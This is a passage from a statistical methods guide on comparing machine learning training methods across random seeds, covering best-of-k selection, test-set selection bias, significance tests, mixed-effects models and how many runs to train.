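The main weakness in treating the seed as a setting is that its benefit doesn't carry over to the next run. If a lower learning rate works better for one researcher, others can usually get some of the benefit on their own data. A good seed reproduces one particular model, and only with the same code, data and often the same hardware. *I Know What I Don't Know* lists "a reproducible training methodology with seed selection" among its contributions. A user with new data could also train several models and keep the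 best, but would have little reason to expect the same seeds to do well again.

Real settings can also look better than they are if a researcher tries each one with a single seed. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compared rules for choosing the training settings of image classifiers. On 12 tasks, one rule gave different settings from ordinary validation, so Zaveri trained both choices with the same five seeds. In 10 of the 12, the winner depended on the seed, and a single run of each would have produced a clear ranking that another seed would have reversed.

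Bethard's procedure compares finished models, while Reimers and Gurevych want to compare methods, so the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Some users care about both, because they will train the method themselves and keep the best of several runs. For them, choosing the best run is part of the training method, and a fair test would repeat both the training runs and the choice many times for each method.

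*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* approximates such a test without the extra training. It resamples the 100 runs of each design, selects the run with the lowest validation loss and records its test loss. It repeats this many times to estimate how often the best of 100 runs of one design would beat the best of 100 runs of another. The strongest designs beat the linear probes in every resample but were nearly indistinguishable from one another, with frequencies of 0.48 and 0.51. This method matches the intended use of the probes better than comparing two chosen runs. However, it probably understates the uncertainty, because a resample of 100 runs contains the original best run 63% of the time and then selects it again. It also leaves out sampling error on the test set.

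### The expected best score for each number of runs

The best development score depends on the number of runs, k, so a paper can report it for several values of k. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting expected validation performance, the average development score of the best of k runs, as a curve against k. A reader who can do only three runs can then look up the score to expect from the best of three, instead of seeing only the best score from 50.

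A researcher who has trained n runs can estimate the curve without training any more. One way is to imagine every possible group of k different runs, take the best score in each group and average the results. If the scores are in order from lowest to highest, the i-th score is the best in C(i − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The estimate is therefore

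Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where vᵢ is the i-th score. Another way is to draw k scores with replacement, so that the same run can appear more than once. The weight on vᵢ is then (i/n)^k − ((i − 1)/n)^k. Suppose five runs have development scores of 85.6%, 86.2%, 86.9%, 87.4% and 88.1%.

| Runs (k) | Groups of different runs | Drawing with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.84% | 86.84% |
| 2 | 87.46% | 87.34% |
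| 3 | 87.77% | 87.58% |
| 5 | 88.10% | 87.82% |

Drawing with replacement gives an estimate that is too low on average, because some draws repeat a run and so contain fewer than k different scores. Using groups of k different runs corrects this, but the corrected estimate is less stable when k is close to n. When k and n are both 5, it is the highest of the five scores, and another five runs could easily have a different maximum. A reliable figure for the best of five requires many more than five runs.

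The curve also includes the luck in the development scores. In the shared example, it would rise by 1.01 points between one run and five, but the true accuracy of the chosen model would rise by only 0.34. To fix this, the researcher can rank the runs by development score and use the same weights, but average their test scores. This requires scoring every run on the test set, which is harmless as long as the scores don't influence any choice.

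Curves for two methods can cross. Suppose method A is 0.4 points worse than method B on average, but the true accuracy of its runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, compared with 0.5 for B. With the same development set and rate of disagreement, choosing the best of five runs adds 0.95 points to A and 0.34 to B, which puts A ahead by 0.2 points. So A is better for a user who will train five models and keep the best, and B is better for a user who will train only once.

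### Choosing on the test data

If a researcher chooses the run with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate both the run's true accuracy and the method's average. In the example, the best of five runs by test accuracy scores 0.82 points above the method's average, and half of that gap is luck. If the researcher then compares this run with a single run of an identical method on the same test set, McNemar's test favours the chosen run 25% of the time, compared with 14% if the researcher had chosen it on the development set.

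*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured this kind of inflation in AUC (also called AUROC) on 2,047 data sets, each a table of items to sort into two classes. In one experiment, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of their average raised the AUC by 0.045 on average. Another experiment tested two learning algorithms with different numbers of seeds. Logistic regression showed no gain, because its training always reaches the same solution. Random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, showed a gain of 0.016 with ten seeds.

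Roth does not explain the difference, but the expected maximum may help explain it. If the gain is c standard deviations, dividing it by c gives the standard deviation of the scores across seeds.

| Seeds | Gain in AUC, random forests | Expected maximum (c) | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 1.16 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 1.54 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 1.97 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 2.25 | 0.011 |
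| 100 | 0.026 | 2.51 | 0.010 |

The implied standard deviation is almost constant, so the simple formula describes the random forests very well. The gain of 0.045 in the first experiment implies a standard deviation of about 0.029, almost three times as large. Both gains are for the best of ten seeds, so the number of seeds can't explain the difference. The scores in the first experiment probably varied more because it used a less stable learning algorithm or calculated each score from fewer items. Neither gain is therefore a general estimate of how much choosing a seed on the test data raises the score.

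Roth calls the gain from seeds pure noise, which assumes that all seeds give models with the same true AUC, but did not measure whether they do. That assumption would be wrong for many neural networks, as it is in the shared example. Roth also concludes that the gain vanishes once a data set has 5,000 items, because the best of ten seeds added 0.059 at 2,000 items and 0.007 at 5,000. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, which would only reduce 0.059 to 0.037. The figures for the larger sizes come from fewer data sets, so the change of data may explain part of the drop.

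The same study shows that some of the gain from choosing on test data can be real. Roth also used test scores to choose the best of ten configurations from several algorithms, and compared it with a single-algorithm procedure that did not use test scores to choose. The gain was still about 0.035 AUC at 100,000 items. Chance adds little with so many items, and most of the gain came from differences between the algorithms. A researcher could have obtained that part by choosing on a development set.

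#### A search that read the test set

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) investigated a mistake in Orcetra, their automated machine learning (AutoML) system. AutoML systems try many models and settings within a time limit and return the best. Orcetra appeared to win on 57.1% of 513 data sets, against 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established rivals. But it scored every candidate on the test set and reported the highest score, while its rivals chose their models on training data and used the test set once.

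Zhang and Zhao first estimated the possible inflation with the formula σ√(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates and σ is the ordinary standard error of one model's accuracy. With about 40 candidates per data set, the estimate averaged 1.30 points. They then ran a corrected version in which they chose a candidate on a validation set but also recorded every candidate's test score. The highest test score averaged only 0.27 points above that of the chosen candidate.

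The estimate is about five times the measured bias for several reasons.

- The standard error σ includes the luck that all candidates share on the same test items, which can't affect which one comes first.
- The expression √(2 ln K) overstates the expected maximum. For 40 candidates it gives 2.72, and the exact value is 2.16.
- The corrected search tried a median of 16 candidates, fewer than the 40 that the estimate assumed.
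- The two figures measure different things. The estimate is the lead of the best candidate over an average one, and the measurement is its lead over a candidate that was already a good choice.

The same is true of the shared example. The formula gives 1.35 points for the best of five runs on the test set, but that run leads the one the development set would have chosen by 0.49 points. Zhang and Zhao therefore treat the formula as a rough screen. A gap smaller than it predicts could be the result of choosing on the test data, but the formula can't measure the size of the bias.

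The bias averaged 0.27 points. It was zero on two thirds of the classification data sets, because the validation set chose the same model as the test set, but on one data set it was 3.25 points. Small biases matter when the competitors are close, and Orcetra's median lead over its best rival on the classification tasks had been only 0.10 points. When Zhang and Zhao changed only how they chose the model, Orcetra's share of wins on 104 data sets fell from 37.5% to 32.7%.

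Orcetra's apparent success came more from extra computing time than from this. It had taken a median of 120 seconds on a 60-second limit. On the data sets that Zhang and Zhao re-ran, its share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and most of the drop came from giving all three systems equal computing time. With both problems fixed, it was not significantly better than either rival. The original p-value against FLAML was about 10⁻⁴⁵ because a small bias that favours the same system on hundreds of data sets produces a pattern of wins that would be very unlikely by chance.

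#### Private entries on a public leaderboard

A company can choose a model on test data without seeing the test items. If a leaderboard lets it score several versions privately and publish only the best, the published score is the maximum of the private scores. The gain is smaller if every version is scored on the same items, because an easy or hard sample then raises or lowers all the scores together. Suppose ten versions have the same true accuracy of 87%, and any two of them disagree on 10% of items. If all ten label the same 2,000 items, the best will score about 0.77 points above its true accuracy on average. If each version gets its own random sample of 2,000 items, the best will score about 1.16 points too high on average. A rival that submitted once has no such advantage, and readers can't correct for it unless the leaderboard publishes the number of private entries.

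## How can two training methods be compared with several runs each?

With several runs of each method, a researcher can measure how much the seed changes the score. Suppose each method has five runs with different seeds, all scored on the same 2,000 test items.

| Method | Accuracy of the five runs | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.0%, 86.1%, 87.4%, 85.8%, 86.7% | 86.6% | 0.65 |
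| B | 85.0%, 86.2%, 84.9%, 85.9%, 85.5% | 85.5% | 0.56 |

The first run of each method is the classifier from the main example. The 2-point gap between those two classifiers was partly luck, since the average gap across runs is 1.1 points.

### Tests on the run scores

Welch's t-test compares the gap between the two means with the variation between runs.

1. Calculate the mean and the variance of each method's run scores.
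2. Divide each variance by the number of runs, add the two results and take the square root. This is the standard error of the gap.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error to get t.
4. Look up t in a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, where

ν = (sA²/kA + sB²/kB)² / ((sA²/kA)²/(kA − 1) + (sB²/kB)²/(kB − 1))

Here kA and kB are the numbers of runs, and sA and sB are the standard deviations. In the example the standard error is 0.38 points, t is 2.86, ν is 7.8 and the p-value is 0.02. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.2 to 2.0 points. The test assumes that the runs are independent and that each method's mean is roughly normally distributed, but it doesn't assume equal variances. With only a few runs, one failed run is enough to break the normality assumption.

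The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores, so a failed run counts as the lowest score no matter how low it is. The test compares every run of A with every run of B and counts how often A scores higher, which here is 22 times out of 25. If the methods were identical, all 252 ways of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. Fourteen are at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 0.056. The test needs at least four runs of each method to reach a p-value below 0.05, because with three the smallest possible p-value is 0.10.

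The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares runs in matched pairs. It takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the pairs that A won. The p-value is the probability of a sum at least this extreme if each difference were equally likely to favour either method. When A wins all k pairs, the p-value is 2/2^k, or 0.063 with five pairs and 0.031 with six. Reimers and Gurevych therefore ask for at least six runs for significance at the 0.05 level and eight for the 0.01 level. They suggest that teams in shared tasks submit six or more models.

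Pairing runs is useful only if the two runs in a pair share some random variation, as they do when both use the same random split of the data. Giving two methods the same seed number usually isn't enough. Bouthillier and colleagues' advice to pair whenever in doubt, on the grounds that it does no harm, is wrong for very small experiments. Three pairs leave two degrees of freedom, so the cut-off for t is 4.30, against 2.78 for an unpaired test with three runs of each method. Unless pairing removes some variance, the gap must be about 50% larger to reach significance. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) pairs its three seeds because all its methods start from the same weights and train on the data in the same order. It also reports an exact sign test, which counts only wins and losses and can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs.

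Welch's test compares average scores, while the Mann-Whitney test depends on how often one method beats the other, so the two can favour different methods. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) fine-tuned the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa on 3,000 Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won 70% to 85% of the comparisons between single runs, but BERT's average was about half a point higher because XLM-RoBERTa was usually only slightly better and occasionally failed badly. XLM-RoBERTa is a reasonable choice for a user who can spot a failed run and retrain, and BERT is for one who can't.

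Reimers and Gurevych checked the tests by comparing 25 runs of a method with 25 other runs of the same method, on seven tasks. The difference was significant in 4.6% to 5.2% of comparisons with Welch's test and 4.7% to 5.0% with the Wilcoxon test, close to the intended 5%. Comparisons of single runs had given 11% to 34%. The gap between the two means shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. On the ACE events task, 95% of the gaps were below 4.32 points with one run each, 1.93 with five and 0.97 with twenty.

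### How often one method beats the other

With enough runs, even a tiny difference between methods becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the difference is also large enough to matter. They measure its size by P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B.

1. Train both methods in pairs, with new seeds for each pair and, if possible, a new division of the data that both methods share.
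2. Calculate the share of pairs in which A scores higher.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for this share with a bootstrap over the pairs.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

They chose 0.75 because it separated ordinary fluctuation from published improvements on their five tasks. If run scores are normally distributed, it corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations, which is 0.67 points in the shared example. To detect a probability of 0.75 reliably, they recommend 29 runs of each method, from the formula

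((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)))² = 28.9

The number grows quickly as the threshold approaches 0.5, and passes 700 at 0.55.

In simulations based on their five tasks, comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real improvements. The rule, with 50 runs of each method, gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30%. Comparing the averages of 50 runs missed about 90%, but this understates how well averaging can work. To match typical published improvements, the simulation required a gap of two standard deviations of a single run's score, regardless of how many runs were averaged. Welch's test would require a much smaller gap with 50 runs, so the simulation doesn't show that the rule is better.

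The second half of step 4, which requires the difference to be large enough to matter, can change the conclusion only with about 60 pairs or more. With 29 pairs, A has to win at least 20 for the lower end of the interval to pass 0.5. Since 20 wins give an interval of about 0.52 to 0.86, the upper end is then always above 0.75.

### Runs and items are both samples

If the 2,000 test items happen to suit method A, every run of A benefits. More runs would measure that advantage more precisely but wouldn't show that it is specific to these items. Knopov and Shvai therefore distinguish the difference between two methods on one test set from the difference on the population that the items came from. When all the runs share a test set, tests on run scores address only the difference on that set. Knopov and Shvai think this is usually what people who compare methods on a benchmark want to know. But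 someone choosing a way to train spam filters needs to know the difference on the population.

For the second question, the gap between the averages of k runs of each method has a variance of

(2s² + v₁)/k + v₂

where s is the standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds. The sampling variance has two parts. The first, v₁, comes from mistakes that change from run to run, and averaging reduces it. The second, v₂, comes from lasting differences in which items each method gets right, and averaging leaves it unchanged. With one run of each method, v₁ + v₂ is the familiar d/n, where d is the share of items on which the two classifiers disagree.

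Counting disagreements separates v₁, the variance that averaging over runs reduces, from v₂, the variance that it doesn't. If two runs of the same method disagree on a share w of the items, on average over the two methods, then v₁ is w/n and v₂ is (d − w)/n, where d is the share on which A and B disagree. In the shared example w and d are both 10%, so v₂ is zero and five runs of each method reduce the standard deviation of the gap from 1.0 points to 0.45, the largest reduction five runs can give. If w is only 5% while d is still 10%, half of the variance remains however many runs are averaged. The standard deviation is then still 1.0 points with one run each, but it is 0.77 with five and never falls below 0.71.

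The table shows what this does to two common tests when the methods are equally accurate on the whole population.

| Runs of each method | Standard deviation of the gap (points) | False positives, paired test on items averaged over runs | False positives, Welch's test on run scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 17% | not possible |
| 3 | 0.71 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 7% | 33% |
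| 20 | 0.54 | 6% | 47% |

Welch's test gets worse with more runs because it leaves out v₂, which becomes the larger part of the variance. The check with identical methods could not have revealed this, because identical methods have the same strengths and so v₂ is zero.

The paired test in the third column averages each item's result over a method's runs, then compares the two methods' averages item by item. Boytsov, Patel and colleagues (2023) used it in *InPars-Light* to compare models that rank documents by relevance to a search query. They trained each model with three seeds, averaged the score on each query over the seeds and ran a paired t-test across queries. The standard error comes entirely from differences between queries, so the test treats the three seeds as fixed. Its conclusion applies to those three models of each kind, and another three might give a different result. The test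 leaves out 2s²/k. As in Knopov and Shvai's simulation, if v₂ is zero, more runs don't lower the false-positive rate, which stays at 17%.

In one of their experiments, for example, extra pretraining seemed to make their largest model substantially worse. They then found that one of the three seeds had failed to converge. After also comparing the best seeds, they concluded that the pretraining neither helped nor did substantial harm. Testing on thousands of queries can establish that the average of three models is worse, but it can't show whether the method fails one time in three or one time in thirty.

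A simple remedy is to combine the two standard errors. In the example with five runs, Welch's test had a standard error of 0.38 points and a p-value of 0.02. If the standard error across items is 0.55 points, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.045. The combined standard error is √(0.38² + 0.55²), or 0.67 points, which gives a p-value of 0.10 and an interval of −0.2 to 2.4 points. Each test alone gives a p-value below 0.05, but there is not enough evidence that method A would beat method B with new seeds on new items. The combined standard error is slightly too large because it counts v₁/k twice.

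A bootstrap that resamples both runs and items can also compare the methods on F1 and other scores that aren't averages over items. Sellam and colleagues introduced one version, the Multi-Bootstrap, with the MultiBERTs collection. It requires each run's answer to each test item.

1. Draw five of A's runs at random with replacement, and five of B's in the same way.
2. Draw 2,000 test items with replacement, and use the same items for every run.
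3. Calculate the average score of the drawn runs of each method on the drawn items, and the gap between the averages.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval.

The bootstrap understates the variance between runs, by a third with three runs and a fifth with five, because the drawn runs include repeats. It also overstates v₁, because v₁ enters through both the runs and the items. In the example where half the sampling variance persists, the bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.68 instead of 0.63 with five runs. If seeds mattered much more than items, the interval would be too narrow, so three runs are too few to rely on the bootstrap.

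A mixed-effects model estimates the parts of the variance separately. For each answer it assumes

score = method average + item difficulty + (method × item) + run effect + remainder

Item difficulty cancels out when both methods label the same items. The variance of the method × item term gives v₂, the run effect gives s² and the remainder gives v₁. Statistical software estimates all three variances together and reports a standard error for the difference between the method averages. When each answer is either right or wrong, the logistic version is more suitable, although its estimates are in log-odds rather than points of accuracy. *Memory or a Clock?* fitted a model of this kind to two agent designs, each trained with the same 30 seeds. Radiology has had similar methods since the 1990s, because several doctors may read the same set of scans, and both the doctors and the scans are samples.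 Knopov and Shvai use training runs in place of doctors.

### How many runs are enough

For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 90% power, the number of runs of each method is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s / δ)²

where δ is the true gap and s is now the standard deviation of the run scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applied this to the Greek model, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Its largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds for each recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. The team could afford neither. Even these numbers are rough. Over the 95% interval for the standard deviation, the number of seeds needed for the largest effect runs from 3 to about 400.

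The Greek study did keep one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point gap between recipes with and without a second phase of training. It estimated the gap across 15 separately trained models and tested it by shuffling models between the two groups, which gave a p-value of 0.0008. The models differed in more than their seeds, so the effect is less likely to depend on one particular configuration.

Three runs estimate s so poorly that a pilot experiment of that size can easily lead to a study that is too small. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence bound for the pilot's variance, instead of the variance itself, substantially reduced this problem. The formula also relies on the normal curve, so it underestimates the number of runs needed when its result is below about five.

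Showing that two methods are equally good can take many more runs than researchers expect. Knopov compared two ways of training an image model and found that their AUROCs differed by less than 0.006. But with two runs of each method, a test for equivalence within a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. In later simulations based on the variance of those runs, such an experiment showed equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were exactly equal, it would take about 12 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

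The formula for n counts only the variation between runs on one test set. To plan for new items as well, the researcher must subtract the part that more runs can't reduce:

k = (2s² + v₁) / ((δ/3.24)² − v₂)

As before, s is the standard deviation of true accuracy. If half the sampling variance persists across runs, detecting a 2-point gap takes six runs of each method instead of the two that the first formula gives. If the gap is smaller than 1.6 points, the denominator is zero or negative, so no number of runs would give 90% power and the researcher needs more test items. The seed calculation in *Memory or a Clock?* leaves out the corresponding term for maps, so it gives the number of seeds needed to detect a gap on the maps that the researchers used.

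### What to vary between runs

Changing only the random seed between runs is enough for a claim about one recipe, with fixed settings and a fixed training set. Bethard considers this too narrow a test for a claim about an architecture. Bouthillier and colleagues also want to make a broader claim, about the average score a method would get with new data and a new search for good settings.

Their ideal procedure repeats everything. For each run it divides the data afresh, searches for the best settings, trains with those settings and new seeds, and scores the result. In their experiments, 100 such runs took 1,070 hours. A cheaper procedure searches for settings once and reuses them in 100 runs with new seeds and new divisions of the data. This took 21 hours, 51 times less. The cheaper runs are not independent, however, because they all inherit whatever was lucky or unlucky about that one search.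 If the correlation between the scores is ρ and each has variance V, the average of k runs has a variance of

V/k + ρV × (k − 1)/k

This never falls below ρV. Bouthillier and colleagues measured how good the average of up to 100 low-compute runs could get, and expressed it as the number of ideal runs whose average would be equally good.

| What changes between the cheap runs | Best precision reached, in ideal runs |
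|---|---|
| Initial weights only | at most 2 |
| Division of the data only | 2 to 10 |
| Everything except the search for settings | 2 to 100 |

The first row is a common practice in deep learning. Changing more things between runs takes no extra computation and makes the average more accurate, even though each change adds noise. This is because the runs then share less of their random error, and averaging reduces only the error they don't share. This matters less for a claim about one fixed training set, because the shared data are then part of what the researcher wants to compare.

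More recently, Eve and colleagues studied repeated random splits, a form of cross-validation that divides the same data into new training and test sets each time. In a simulated prediction task with 100 training examples, they compared 20 training runs on 20 different splits with 20 runs on a single split. Using different splits cut the standard deviation of the estimate's error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0. Retraining on one split can't remove the error that comes from which items happen to be in the test set, and if the method has no randomness, every run gives the same result.

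They express the benefit as a sample gain, the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally small sampling error. After 20 splits, the gain reached about 11 on real data, which consisted of tissue images and Yelp reviews. This is more than an older rule of thumb suggests. With a fifth of the data held out each time, the rule predicts a gain of about 4 from 20 splits and never more than 5. It assumes that testing an item a second time gives no new information. But models trained on different data make different mistakes, so a second test does add some. The gain from K splits is approximately

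K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

where ω, the redundancy, is the share of data held out multiplied by the correlation between two models' errors on items that both were tested on. A correlation of 0.25 gives an ω of 0.05 and a gain of 10 after 20 splits. A correlation of 1 gives the older rule's 4. Researchers can estimate ω after three to five splits and stop if it is high.

Additional splits can be more useful if the search for settings is repeated within each one. For a small neural network on simulated data, the gain after 20 splits rose from 6.8 with fixed settings to 14.2 with a grid search in every split. For an ensemble of decision trees, the gain hardly changed because the search chose nearly the same settings each time.

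Although the splits give better estimates, an ordinary t-test on 20 of them isn't valid, because they reuse the same data and their scores are correlated. Dietterich rejected the resampled t-test for the same mistake. Bouthillier and colleagues' rule has this weakness too when all the pairs come from one data set, and they say they can't guarantee its error rate in practice. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) correct for the correlation by multiplying the variance of the differences between two methods by 1/K plus the ratio of test to training items, instead of by 1/K alone, for K splits. With a fifth of the data held out, the ratio is 0.25 and doesn't shrink as K grows.

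Eve and colleagues tried this corrected test on three image networks, one of which was clearly the weakest. With 400 or 640 training images, averages over 20 splits ranked that network below both others in all 50 repetitions, while a single split did so 72% to 78% of the time. The corrected test reached significance in only about 10% of repetitions with 400 images and 26% to 32% with 640. The test has low power, though it seldom reported a difference that wasn't there. *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for predicting how people respond to a treatment, instead estimates the correlation for each data set and pair of methods, using the chance that two seeds share test or training items and the share of the variance that comes from the choice of test items. This estimate is also meant to err on the side of caution.

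Many benchmarks have a fixed test set that researchers can't redraw without losing comparability with earlier results. They can still vary the seed, the data order and perhaps the training sample, and use the bootstrap or the mixed-effects model to account for variation among the test items. Resampling can't show whether the benchmark resembles the intended use. Knopov and Shvai note that researchers need several benchmarks for that.

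### A procedure for each budget

With one run of each method, the evidence is mainly about the two trained models. The researcher should:

1. Score both models on the same items and report McNemar's test and the confidence interval for the gap, as a claim about those models.
2. Look for repeated runs of a similar method on similar data, and use their s in the standard error √(2s² + d/n) for any claim about the methods.
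3. Spend any spare computation on retraining one of the methods with a new seed, before trying further variations. Two runs can reveal a large seed effect, although they can't prove that the effect is small.

If full-size runs are too expensive to repeat, it may still be possible to repeat smaller ones. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) trained language models at several scales and repeated the comparison with three seeds at one of them. It used a one-sided Welch test to show that the new design was better, and an equivalence test to show that two of the other designs performed about the same. Applying these results to other scales assumes that the seed variance there is similar.

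Three to five runs of each method allow a rough estimate of the seed variance, and the analysis should stay simple:

1. Fix the number of runs and the rule for restarting failed ones in advance, and make them the same for both methods.
2. Change the seed, the data order and anything else that costs nothing to change. If the data set is small and has no official test set, also divide it afresh for each pair of runs, and use the corrected test.
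3. Report every run's score, along with the means and standard deviations.
4. On a fixed test set, run Welch's test with its t cut-off. With three runs of each method, the gap must be at least 2.3 standard deviations of the run scores to be significant, and with five it must be at least 1.5. In the shared example these are 1.6 and 1.0 points.
5. Calculate the standard error across items from the seed averages, combine it with Welch's and use the result for any claim about new items.

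Rank tests are of little use with so few runs per method. If the standard error across test items is larger than the standard error across runs, adding test items will help more than adding runs.

With ten or more runs, the researcher can estimate the parts of the variance separately. The main analysis should be a mixed-effects model or a bootstrap over runs and items, with the Mann-Whitney test as a check on whether a few failed runs account for the result. The report should include each method's failure rate and the share of pairs in which A beat B. Bouthillier and colleagues' rule becomes practical at about 29 runs. If the claim is about an architecture rather than a fixed recipe, repeating the search for settings a few times is probably a better use of computation than running many more seeds with the settings from a single search.
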